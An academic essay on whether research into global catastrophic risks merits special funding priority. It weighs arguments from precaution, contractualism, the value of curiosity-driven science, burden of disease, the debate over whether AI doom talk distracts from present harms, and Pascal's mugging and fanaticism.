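In *On Genies and Bottles*, Koepsell (2009) puts more weight on restraint. Codes of medical ethics protect research subjects, and Koepsell would extend that protection to all of humanity when results could be catastrophic. His main example is smallpox, which doctors had eliminated from nature by the end of the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union kept frozen samples, and some scientists argued for keeping them so that research could continue. Koepsell holds those scientists partly responsible for the danger that remains. Their successors now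 justify studying smallpox by citing the threat of bioterrorism, which he thinks would hardly exist if governments had destroyed the samples.

A common defence of dangerous research is that someone will make the discovery eventually, so well-meaning people should make it first. Koepsell objects that this would justify studying anything. He proposes a rough test, which allows the research only if:

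likelihood that others discover and use it + benefit of studying it now > risk

Koepsell scores each term from 0 to 100. For smallpox research, he suggests 70 for the likelihood, 10 for the benefit and 90 for the risk. The likelihood and benefit add up to 80, which is less than the risk, so scientists should refrain. If the likelihood were 81, they could go ahead. The scores are guesses, so a small change in judgement can reverse the verdict, and adding a likelihood to a benefit has no clear meaning. Koepsell also calls the test a crude utilitarian calculation, so his duty of restraint depends partly on the kind of weighing that a separate duty was supposed to replace.

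Koepsell does allow that knowledge of a specific threat, such as a terrorist group's experiments, could justify research on defences. So a person who created a risk may have a duty to study it or to leave it alone, depending on whether the study would make other people safer. Companies and governments that create a risk could also meet their duty by paying independent researchers, who have less reason to conclude that there is no problem.

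### Debts to the past and the virtues of a civilisation

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord adds two reasons for protecting humanity's future that don't depend on how many people will live in it. The first is an obligation to past generations. We inherited language, medicine, institutions and knowledge from about ten thousand generations, and we can't return the benefit to people who are dead. Ord suggests that we can meet the obligation by passing the inheritance on. He draws on the eighteenth-century statesman Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. The second reason is that we may have wrongs to put right, such as damage to the environment, and extinction would end any chance of doing so.

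A debt to earlier generations is a reason to avoid extinction in particular, since a disaster that killed half of humanity would leave survivors to carry on. It doesn't determine how much a funder should spend. It also isn't obvious why the debt is a stronger reason to support research on catastrophe than other research. A mathematician who proves a new theorem is also continuing a project that earlier generations began, and a historian may do more than an astronomer to preserve what those generations left.

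For his second reason, Ord asks us to think of humanity as a single agent with its own virtues and vices. Seen this way, our neglect of existential risk looks imprudent, like the behaviour of an adolescent who takes huge risks for short-term pleasure.

Prudence supports research more directly than gratitude does, because a prudent person finds out what might go wrong before deciding what to do. But a prudent person also acts on what they know, and doesn't spend all their spare time looking for new dangers. The analogy is also weaker because a prudent adult gives up a pleasure today for their own later benefit, while humanity would be asking some people to give things up for others. Someone who is short of food now might fairly ask why prudence should count more than compassion, which Ord also includes among the virtues a civilisation needs.

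### Whether precaution forbids every choice

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of precaution are paralysing. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one such version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment even where scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

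Sunstein objects that every option carries risks. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and patients may die if a government delays a new drug for further tests. A rule against doing anything that threatens serious harm would therefore forbid the ban and the delay too. The same problem arises in research. Studying a dangerous virus might lead to an accidental release, but refusing to study it might leave the world without a vaccine.

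Sunstein grants in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, much as people buy smoke alarms and insurance. In later books he defended a more limited precautionary principle for catastrophes. Shue and Gardiner can reply that their conditions already do what Sunstein asks, because they limit precaution to cases where one choice risks catastrophe and the alternative has a bearable cost, so the two choices are not equally dangerous.

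Steigleder and colleagues think this reply fails for climate change, which was meant to be the best example. Nobody yet knows in enough detail how a global energy system without carbon emissions would work, including for ships and aircraft, or how to build one in time. A government might pass a climate policy so strict that voters elect a new government that does nothing. Some measures may also carry catastrophic risks of their own. If so, we have to compare the dangers on each side, and we can't do that with a rule that only requires avoiding catastrophe.

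Their objection undermines precaution as a complete guide, but it strengthens the case for some research. Calling for more study can be an excuse for delay when we already know the remedy, but if every available remedy is dangerous or might not work, we have to look for a better one. The case for that search rests on the value of information, however, so it again supports only priority in degree.

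### The person who needs help now

A different objection to giving catastrophe research special priority comes from contractualism, the view most closely associated with T. M. Scanlon that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists test a principle by comparing the complaints that individuals could make against it, one person at a time, so many small complaints do not add up to a large one. For example, preventing a million people's headaches could never justify letting one person die.

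Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), argues that we should look at each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be lucky. In his example, a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 1-in-1,000 chance of death and otherwise leaves them unharmed. About 1,000 children will die if we choose the second, but Frick thinks we may choose it because it gives every child the better prospect.

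This approach makes each beneficiary's claim to protection from catastrophe look weak. Shulman and Thornley's programme would lower each American's risk of death by about 1 in 1,800. A patient who will certainly die without treatment has a far stronger claim than any one of those Americans, even though the programme would save far more lives in expectation.

The comparison with bednets is less clear, because they too reduce risk for people who would mostly have survived. Suppose a net costs $5 and protects two children, and it takes $4,000 worth of nets, or 800 nets, to save one life. Each child's risk then falls by 1 in 1,600, which is hardly more than each American would get from the whole programme. But a donor with only $1 million could buy enough nets to lower the risk of 400,000 children by 1 in 1,600 each. As a proportional share of a $400 billion programme, the same money would lower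 each American's risk by about 1 in 720 million. The children's complaints are then far stronger than the Americans'. Contractualism may therefore count heavily against a donation to catastrophe research and much less against a government programme that includes the same research. A contractualist could reply for the donor that we should judge the principle under which everyone contributes, and not each contribution by itself.

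Emma Curran argues in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022) that changing how we treat risk does not rescue longtermist projects. We could look instead at the people who would actually die if we did nothing, each of whom would lose a whole life. But we would still have to discount their complaints by the chance that the catastrophe happens and that our project prevents it, because otherwise the remotest danger to anyone could outweigh every present need. Once discounted, their complaints are again very weak compared with the complaint of someone we could help now.

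Other philosophers deny that the case for prevention gets weaker when the benefit is a small reduction in risk for each of many people. One reason is that the effects of refusing such measures add up. If a society turned down 100 measures, each of which would have cut everyone's risk of death by 1 in 1,800, each person would be left with an extra risk of roughly 1 in 18. Everyone could then complain about the policy of refusing, even if nobody had much of a complaint about any single refusal. This reply works only for dangers where a realistic programme would noticeably reduce each person's risk. It gives little support to a project that, even in total, would reduce each person's risk by less than one in a million.

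A contractualist can also accept reasons that don't rest on any individual's complaint. Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity's own value gives us reason to sustain it, apart from the number of happy lives that would follow. That could support research on extinction without counting future lives, but it does not settle how to weigh humanity's survival against the life of a person who is dying now.

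Curran's argument concerns complaints about not being helped. People put in danger by others have a different and usually stronger complaint. Nobody caused the asteroids, so someone who wants a better telescope to track them can only ask for help and must compete with everyone else who needs it. People living below a leaking laboratory can demand that its owners find the leak and stop the work until they do. Shue sees climate change in the same way. He says our emissions are making the world more dangerous for future people, so we are doing more than failing to protect them. On that view, those who create a catastrophic risk cannot refuse to study it on the grounds that the money would save more lives elsewhere.

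## The case against special priority

Opponents of special priority think research on catastrophe should compete for money and talent on the same terms as other research, and should get them only when it promises more good. They can hold this view without thinking that catastrophes are unlikely, or that a death in one matters less than any other. Some of them also doubt that a funder can tell in advance which research promises more. That doubt counts against giving catastrophe research more of the ordinary kind of priority, as well as against giving it a special kind.

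### Discoveries that nobody ordered

In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, Flexner (1939) describes asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the world's most useful scientist. Eastman chose Guglielmo Marconi, for the radio. Flexner replied that Marconi had added only the last technical detail. James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory by 1865, Heinrich Hertz had detected the waves in the 1880s, and neither had cared whether the work was useful.

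One of his medical examples is more directly relevant to catastrophe. As a student in Strasbourg in the 1870s, Paul Ehrlich neglected his dissections and spent long hours staining tissue with dyes. When his professor asked what he was doing, he said he was just trying things out. A fellow student later used Ehrlich's methods to stain bacteria, which helped researchers tell different kinds apart. In 1872, a funder who wanted to prevent epidemics would have had no reason to pay for Ehrlich's dyes.

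In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) gives a reason to expect such cases. He compares scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle, who will finish fastest if they work in sight of one another, so that each can respond whenever somebody fits a piece. Nobody could plan the work from above, because each step depends on what the earlier ones revealed. Polanyi thinks scientists coordinate in this way without a central authority, much as buyers and sellers do in a market, and that steering them towards some other goal holds science back. He recalls that when he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme in January 1945 what technical use the theory of relativity might have, neither could think of one. The atomic bomb, which he counts as such a use, was first tested six months later.

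If Flexner and Polanyi are right, a funder who moves money from curiosity-driven science to research on catastrophe gives up discoveries that nobody can predict, some of which might have prevented a catastrophe. A comparison of expected benefits will tend to miss this loss because nobody can estimate it project by project.

But Flexner picked his examples from research that turned out to be useful. To find out whether curiosity is a better guide than stakes, we would also have to count the curiosity-driven work that led nowhere and the directed work that succeeded. Flexner admits that the waste looks enormous, and he describes some directed successes himself. Frederick Banting was looking for a treatment for diabetes when he discovered insulin, and Ehrlich later searched for a drug against syphilis until he found salvarsan. By then, Flexner says, scientists had built up enough "useless" knowledge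 to make practical questions worth asking. Asteroid detection had reached that stage by the 1990s, since astronomers already knew how to find asteroids and calculate their orbits. Directed work can also produce surprises, as when Louis Pasteur studied problems in brewing and arrived at general theories.

Undirected research can be dangerous too. Dijkgraaf, a physicist who later ran the Princeton institute Flexner founded, writes that Flexner "unintentionally enabled the nuclear and digital revolutions". One of Flexner's first appointments was Albert Einstein, who wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 urging him to start an atomic bomb project. Flexner thought scientists were no more to blame for weapons than for earthquakes. Even if he was right about blame, a funder who can't foresee which discoveries will be dangerous has a reason to pay someone to watch for dangerous ones.

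Flexner's deepest reason for supporting research is that satisfying curiosity justifies it, useful or not, just as it justifies music and art. He wrote this in 1939, when, he said, the world's hatreds threatened civilisation itself. That is a good reason to keep some money for such work however high the stakes are elsewhere, though it doesn't settle how much. In *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, Hartl (2012) similarly takes Polanyi's warnings about outside influence seriously but argues for a more moderate conclusion.

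### What ordinary research is worth

A funder who wants to move money out of ordinary science needs to know roughly what that money achieves there. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, estimates that the average dollar spent on science does about 60 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A little over half of the benefit comes from higher incomes and the rest from better health. The gain to each person is tiny and arrives late. Clancy allows 20 years for a discovery to become a technology, and another 54 for it to reach the average person in the world.

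Clancy's scale implies that a healthy year of life is worth $100,000, so science buys the equivalent of one healthy year for about $1,700. Shulman and Thornley's programme against catastrophes saves a life for $80,000 on their cautious figures and $16,000 on their preferred ones. If each person saved would otherwise lose 40 healthy years, that is $2,000 or $400 per healthy year. The comparison is rough, because Clancy also counts people not yet born and discounts the future. Still, it suggests that, leaving out the distant future, ordinary science and catastrophe prevention cost a similar amount per healthy year, and that moving money from one to the other means giving up real benefits.

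Science also creates dangers, and most of Clancy's report asks whether they outweigh the benefits. The main worry is that advances in biology will soon let small groups engineer deadly viruses. Clancy starts with a parent who can halt science for one year, which would spare their child and grandchild one year of this danger. Let *d* be the extra chance per year of dying in an engineered pandemic. A year of science then costs the family 2 × *d* lives. In return, the grandchild's life is 0.125 per cent better because of higher income and 0.261 per cent better because of better health. The costs and benefits are equal when:

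2 × *d* = 0.125% + 0.261%, or *d* ≈ 0.19%

In Clancy's full model, the break-even risk is 0.13 to 0.15 per cent a year. Clancy compares it with forecasts from a tournament in which biosecurity experts debated with superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The superforecasters' answers imply an extra risk of about 0.0021 per cent a year, and the experts' imply 0.0385 per cent. Both are well below the break-even figure, so the benefits of science outweigh its dangers, provided civilisation survives them.

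Including extinction in the model changes the result. On the experts' forecasts, speeding up science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than 100 to 500 years of the world's present welfare. On the superforecasters' much lower forecasts, the future would have to be worth more than 20,000 to 100,000 years. Even the restricted estimate that Greaves and MacAskill use, in which humanity lasts about a million years, is above both thresholds. A longtermist who accepted this version of the model would therefore want more research on catastrophe, but would also have to doubt the value of faster science in general.

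Clancy doesn't go that far. He suspects the experts of general pessimism, partly because the forecasters who worried most about AI also gave much higher odds of a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, killing a tenth of humanity. He puts the chance that they are right at 1 in 4. If they are, he sees an even chance that new discoveries still affect the danger, and an even chance that faster science would fail to bring defences sooner:

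1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 6%

Clancy thinks there is about a 6 per cent chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk. He grants that a large enough loss in those cases could still outweigh the expected benefits, but he distrusts models that extrapolate so far beyond experience. He advises treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals and funding both, with more weight on faster science.

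Funding research on catastrophe alongside other research is easier while the field is small. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends nearly $50 billion a year on medical research. A cut of 0.06 per cent would free $30 million, enough to double what the main foundation working on AI risk spent in 2021. The projects that lost their grants would mostly be those that reviewers had ranked lowest. Even the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley propose for AI safety and governance is only 2 per cent of the NIH budget. This is probably the best reply to Flexner and Polanyi, but it weakens as the field grows. The 15.8 per cent of GDP in Jones's model is over four times what the United States spends on all research and development.

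### Whether free scientists look in the right places

Polanyi's case for leaving scientists alone is weaker if they don't explore widely without direction. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, Currie doubts that undirected scientists explore widely. He distinguishes "cold" searches, which test answers close to those a field already accepts, from "hot" searches, which jump to distant ones. For example, improving an asteroid telescope is a cold search, while asking what else in space could destroy us is a hot one.

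Currie thinks the study of existential risk needs hot searches. Many of the possible events have no precedent, and some may come from sources nobody has thought of. These events also involve many connected systems. An extreme solar flare, for example, could knock out all satellites, and researchers would need to combine several disciplines to work out the effects on trade, health and politics.

Scientists have strong reasons to search cold instead. They depend on colleagues to approve their grants and papers, and funders usually want goals stated in advance. Work that crosses disciplines tends to appear in less prestigious journals. Even an open-minded interest in a radical idea can damage a scientist's reputation. Currie cites a report in *Nature* that only three or four in a hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post. Young researchers facing those odds can't take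 many risks with their careers.

Currie calls a scientific community "well adapted" when its incentives promote the results we want, given how hard the subject is to study. By that standard, he judges science badly adapted to existential risk. If he is right, freedom from government direction isn't enough to produce the wide exploration that Flexner and Polanyi hoped for. But his argument also raises a problem for supporters of special priority, because a funder who sends more money through the same committees may get cautious work relabelled as research on catastrophic risk. The remedies Currie mentions, such as grants for exploratory work and journals that publish any sound result, would also help curiosity-driven science.

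Currie calls his list of causes speculative, and some evidence suggests that scientists respond well to danger. Clancy reports that about 5 per cent of new papers after May 2020 were related to Covid-19, and that researchers started even more clinical trials than would be expected from the potential death toll. But they did so after the pandemic had begun. Nobody could respond that way to an extinction, so this evidence is reassuring only if a smaller disaster comes first.

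### What informed citizens would choose

The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks science is "well ordered" when it pursues the questions that citizens would choose after learning enough to form considered preferences. As Currie summarises it, citizens would weigh those preferences against how efficiently each line of research could satisfy them, and against its financial cost and ethical drawbacks. On Kitcher's view, neither scientists' curiosity nor the size of the stakes should settle what gets studied.

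Kitcher (2024) argues in *The Scientist, Qua Scientist, Is an Ethical Agent* that society supports science so that it will contribute to human progress. In his view, scientists who take that support and produce only trivial benefits are failing in their role, however fascinating they find the work. He also gives an example that should worry anyone who wants experts on catastrophe to set priorities. In the early twentieth century, some geneticists feared that harmful mutations were accumulating and that the West was in decline. Believing they were protecting civilisation, they looked for genes for crime and "feeble-mindedness", and their work influenced policies of sterilising people and turning away immigrants.

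On Kitcher's view, research on catastrophe deserves whatever priority informed citizens would give it. Nobody knows how much that is, though a survey by Schubert and colleagues offers a hint. The share of Americans who found extinction uniquely bad rose from under a quarter to about three quarters when respondents were told to assume that survivors would have a very long and much better future. But citizens in a real deliberation would first have to decide whether to believe in such a future.

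Kitcher would take the stakes into account. He praises the climate scientist James Hansen for warning Congress in 1988, and says Hansen would have been right to speak out even without conclusive evidence. So citizens could follow Kitcher's procedure and still give catastrophe research an enormous budget. He objects to researchers or philanthropists claiming priority for it on everyone's behalf. Currie adds that the efficiency of a line of research depends partly on scientists' incentives. Even if citizens choose well, poor incentives could lead to poor results.

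### The burden of disease

Another way to set priorities is by how much death and disability each disease causes now. James Flory and Philip Kitcher argued in 2004 for a "fair share" rule, under which each disease should get research money in proportion to the suffering it causes worldwide. Clancy reproduces a comparison of 107 disease categories in which NIH funding in 2008 roughly matched the number of Americans each one killed, though no official policy required it. The match with deaths worldwide is much worse. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, mostly young African children, and hardly any Americans. Someone who puts the worst off first would want to correct this mismatch before funding research on extinction.

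Taken literally, the rule gives no funding to a disease that hasn't killed anyone yet. A funder who followed it in the summer of 2019 would have spent nothing on the threat of a new coronavirus. The obvious fix is to count expected deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the superforecasters' extra risk from engineered pandemics comes to about 170,000 deaths a year, and the experts' comes to about 3.1 million. Malaria would therefore rank well above engineered pandemics by the superforecasters' estimate and far below them by the experts'. With this change, the rule supports priority in degree, but how much depends on which forecast we believe.

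An advocate for the worst off can argue that a child in a malarial region is already badly off, whereas a pandemic would also kill many people who have had long and comfortable lives. Contractualists make a similar argument by comparing individual complaints. The poorest people would probably also suffer most in a global catastrophe, because they have the least food and medical care to fall back on. This reduces the conflict between helping the worst off and researching catastrophic risk, but doesn't remove it.

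But much of what the worst off need is money for things that already exist, such as bednets, rather than research. If their needs take priority over research on catastrophic risk for that reason, they also take priority over research on prime numbers and better paint. Someone who wants all research to compete on equal terms can't apply this standard only to research on catastrophic risk.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

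Public attention is limited as well, and some critics think that warnings of catastrophe use it up. They make this complaint most often about AI. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, discusses a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI does today. Researchers interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made similar points. The present harms include biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Some critics add that talk of all-powerful machines benefits technology companies by attracting investors and weakening the case for regulation.

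*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested the claim about attention. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each, one group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat, other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first experiment then rated what AI was capable of causing. Those in the second rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how great their impact would be, and those in the third gave all three ratings.

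If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should rate the immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table gives the difference between the two groups' ratings. The figure in brackets is roughly the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
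|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm. The only result that points towards distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which did not recur in the larger third one. In the first experiment, the headlines made people rate AI as *more* capable of immediate harm. In every group of the third experiment, people thought that AI was more capable of immediate harm than of existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

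This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people dismiss present harms. It doesn't rule out a small effect, since the third experiment's estimate for impact is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Participants also answered after reading only a few headlines, which is very different from years of news coverage. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is simply untrue. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present problems.

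The communication specialists Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action, and that concern about AI rises more when people hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, warnings of extinction compete poorly for public attention, and campaigners for catastrophe research may gain less from them than critics fear.

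None of these findings shows how funding is allocated. A participant can give both dangers a 9 out of 10, but a foundation has to divide a limited budget between them. Legislators and grant committees might also react differently from people taking an online survey. Price accepts that funders have to choose, but he thinks this is a reason for the two groups of researchers to work together, since good regulation of AI has to cover both kinds of risk.

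The small size of the field is a weaker reply here than it was to Flexner and Polanyi. Suppose a foundation spends $8 million a year on AI's present harms and $2 million on its catastrophic risks. If it doubles the second budget without raising more money, researchers who study present harms lose a quarter of their funding, though science as a whole is barely affected. If a new donor provides the extra $2 million, they lose nothing, unless that donor would otherwise have supported them. Finding out which is more common would require tracing where the money for catastrophe research came from and what its donors funded before.

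## How likely a catastrophe must be before it earns priority

The expected benefits of research on a catastrophe depend on how likely the catastrophe is. Longtermists can reply that the probability hardly matters if enough future lives are at stake, but many philosophers suspect that an argument is flawed if it works for almost any probability.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

The usual illustration is Pascal's mugging, a story that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named and Bostrom turned into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, gives a version in which a stranger offers a thousand quadrillion happy days (10<sup>18</sup>), to be delivered by magic. Suppose you put the chance that the stranger is telling the truth at 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>:

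10<sup>18</sup> × 1/10<sup>15</sup> = 1,000 expected happy days

That is nearly three years of happiness for a wallet, so on expected value you should pay. If you lower the chance to 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>, the offer is worth only about 15 minutes of happiness, but the stranger can then promise a million times more. Unless the probability you assign falls as fast as the promised reward grows, some promise will be large enough for its expected value to justify paying.

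The economist Robin Hanson suggested that any one person is very unlikely to be in a position to affect an enormous number of others, and that the larger the number, the less likely this is. If a promise 1,000 times larger is also 1,000 times less credible, its expected value is no higher. But Yudkowsky pointed out that someone who reasons this way would have to reject even overwhelming evidence that they had such influence. Longtermists think people alive today do have such influence, because our choices could affect 10<sup>24</sup> descendants or more.

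Fanaticism is the general principle behind the mugging. It holds that for any modest good and any probability above zero, however tiny, some finite good is so large that having that probability of it is better than having the modest good for certain. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, also states the principle for bad outcomes, where some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse than any given bad outcome. A fanatical funder would therefore make large sacrifices to lower a minute risk of such a disaster very slightly.

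In the main example in Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism*, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets, which we assume is certain to prevent one death from malaria. Or the donor can fund speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. This research has a tiny chance of letting conscious minds live for ever, which would create infinitely many happy lives. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, and even if the $2,000 would otherwise save a billion people.

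### Accepting the long shot

Wilkinson finds this verdict counterintuitive but defends it. He distrusts our intuitions about small probabilities because they are often clearly wrong. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

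Wilkinson also gives an argument that originated with Nicholas Beckstead. A 99.9999 per cent chance of saving 10 billion lives seems better than saving one life for certain. Lowering the chance by another millionth of itself, in exchange for vastly more lives, seems better again. After about 14 million such steps, the chance of saving anyone is below 1 in a million, and further steps can make it as small as we like. If every step is an improvement, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. To avoid this conclusion, one has to say that at some step no number of extra lives could make up for a tiny drop in the chance. Wilkinson grants that some people will find that easier to accept than fanaticism.

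A common way to resist prioritizing very unlikely catastrophes is to hold that additional good counts for less and less, up to a ceiling. But then the value of a gamble depends on how much good the world already contains. A funder might have to find out how well people lived in ancient Egypt before choosing between bednets and a telescope, though neither can affect the ancient Egyptians.

Kosonen's story "Pascal's Hell" shows the harm that accepting fanaticism could do. Satan offers humanity a toss of a coin heavily biased toward tails. If the coin lands heads, he will create an unimaginable number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then he will return with the same offer. The chance of even one head in 20 million tosses is far below 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, but the prize is so large that accepting always has the higher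 expected value. People who maximize expected value accept every time and almost certainly suffer for a billion years.

Fanaticism is also a poor basis for giving priority to research on catastrophe as we normally understand it. Under fanaticism, positronium research takes priority over an asteroid telescope, and something stranger may take priority over both. A project with a 1-in-10<sup>100</sup> chance of creating a paradise may also have a similar chance of preventing one, and nobody has evidence about which chance is larger.

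### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Bradley Monton proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that we treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. One of his reasons is that we live only once, and a human life is too short to take the same long shot often enough to expect to do well on average. Wilkinson replies that this argument works better for self-interest than for morality, because how well the world goes depends on the decisions of a great many people. If all of them maximise expected value, some of the long shots will succeed.

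It is hard to say where the threshold should be, and any threshold is useless without a rule for grouping outcomes. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set it at 1 in 10,000. Before astronomers began their surveys, the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide would hit Earth was about 1 in 5,000 per century, which is above Buffon's threshold, but 1 in 500,000 per year, which is below it. Similarly, a 1-in-1,000 risk from engineered viruses is above the threshold, but if we divide it equally among a hundred possible viruses, each poses a risk of 1 in 100,000 and we would ignore them all.

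Kosonen thinks money pumps are a particularly difficult problem for thresholds. A money pump is a series of choices that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. In a simplified example, a foundation that ignores probabilities below 1 in 10,000 plans to fund a search with a 1-in-5,000 chance of averting a billion deaths. It could instead fund a clinic that would save 100 people for certain. Either project needs a permit, and there is a 1-in-10 chance that the government will grant it.

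Before the government decides, the search has a 1-in-50,000 chance of success, which the foundation treats as zero. The clinic is expected to save 10 lives, so the foundation pays a small fee to switch to it. If the government then grants the permit, the search's chance of success rises to 1 in 5,000. The foundation now prefers the search and pays a second fee to return to its original plan. If the government refuses the permit, the foundation has paid one fee for nothing. In both cases it would have done better by never switching.

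The foundation could avoid the loss by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it, but then it would sometimes have to act against its current ranking of the options. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the threshold rule, even one whose threshold varies with the context, either leads back to fanatical verdicts or produces circular preferences, in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A.

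### A weaker rule

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) replaces expected value with a more modest principle. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. For example, suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both give an even chance of at least $1, but only the tails ticket gives any chance of $2, so the tails ticket dominates. On Tarsney's view, we may choose any option that no other option dominates.

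By itself, this rule permits too much. It allows someone to prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 lives to a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000. But Tarsney argues that we also have to consider how uncertain we are about the amount of value in the rest of the universe.

Suppose we can either do nothing or take a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or to cause one death. For any given total value of the universe, a successful gamble brings the universe up to that total if the rest of it is up to two lives short. A failed gamble takes the universe below that total if the rest of it has less than one life to spare. If our uncertainty about the value of the rest of the universe is spread widely enough, being up to two lives short is almost twice as likely as having less than one to spare. The gamble therefore improves our chance of reaching *every* total, so we have to take it.

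A gamble with a small chance of success needs better odds than expected value requires. Suppose a gamble has a 50 per cent chance of causing one death and some smaller chance of saving 2,000 lives. Its expected value is positive if the smaller chance is above 0.025 per cent. In Tarsney's example, which assumes only modest uncertainty about the rest of the universe, the gamble dominates doing nothing only if that chance is above 0.3 per cent.

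Tarsney also compares saving one life for certain with a tiny chance of securing an astronomically large future. If our uncertainty about the universe is on the scale of a billion lives, the gamble can't dominate when its chance of success is much below 1 in a billion, so we may take it or refuse it. Greater uncertainty lowers this threshold, and saving more lives for certain raises it in proportion.

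We can apply this to Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for AI safety. A donor with $4,000 can either save one life with bednets or lower existential risk by 1 in 25 billion. A government with $1 billion can either save 250,000 lives or lower the risk by 1 in 100,000. Both may buy bednets if our uncertainty is on the scale of a billion lives, but must fund AI safety if it is on the scale of a trillion.

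The rule treats small donors and governments alike, which is an advantage over a fixed threshold. But it makes their priorities depend on how many beings might live in distant galaxies, which resembles the dependence on ancient Egypt. Tarsney thinks our real uncertainty is much greater than a billion lives, so his rule may require many gambles that look Pascalian. He would regard that as an important discovery about what we should do rather than an objection. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), he goes further, arguing that nobody can consistently satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality.

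### The risk and the difference a grant makes

These difficulties arise only when the probabilities are tiny, and a 5 per cent risk is not tiny. Few people would board a plane with a 5 per cent chance of crashing. But even if a catastrophe is that likely, the chance that one more project prevents it may be tiny.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people. Suppose also that spending $100 billion on research and defences would lower that chance to 4 per cent, with each dollar reducing it by the same amount.

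| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| The catastrophe happens if nobody acts | 1 in 20 |
| The whole $100 billion effort prevents it | 1 in 100 |
| A single $1 million grant prevents it | 1 in 10 million |

A funder who used Buffon's threshold would refuse the grant, although it would save 800 lives in expectation at $1,250 each, which is better value than bednets. If 100,000 funders all refused for the same reason, nobody would fund the effort, and 80 million expected lives would be lost.

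Kosonen discusses avoiding this result by asking whether the contributors *together* have a large enough chance of making a difference. Zhao also looks beyond the single choice, arguing in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value consistently over a series of decisions, and that the series should guide each choice within it.

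This argument is most persuasive when the series as a whole is reasonably likely to produce a success. If a hundred independent projects each have a 1-in-100 chance of success, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. If each has a 1-in-10-billion chance, the chance that any will succeed is still only 1 in 100 million, which would do little to reassure a funder who worries about wasting everything on long shots.

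It can also be hard to say who belongs to a joint effort. A positronium researcher could claim to be part of a project that will employ millions of people over thousands of years. It seems reasonable to count only those who already contribute or can be expected to. A funder who wants a threshold should apply it to the joint effort defined this way, and then judge the grant by its marginal value, since a useless grant could otherwise qualify just by belonging to a useful field.

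Some joint efforts still have very small chances of preventing extinction. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $250 billion on health systems would lower the risk of extinction from a pandemic by about 1 in 2.2 million. Finding all remaining asteroids over 10 kilometres wide would lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 300 billion. By this measure, searching for the largest asteroids is much more Pascalian than working on AI safety.

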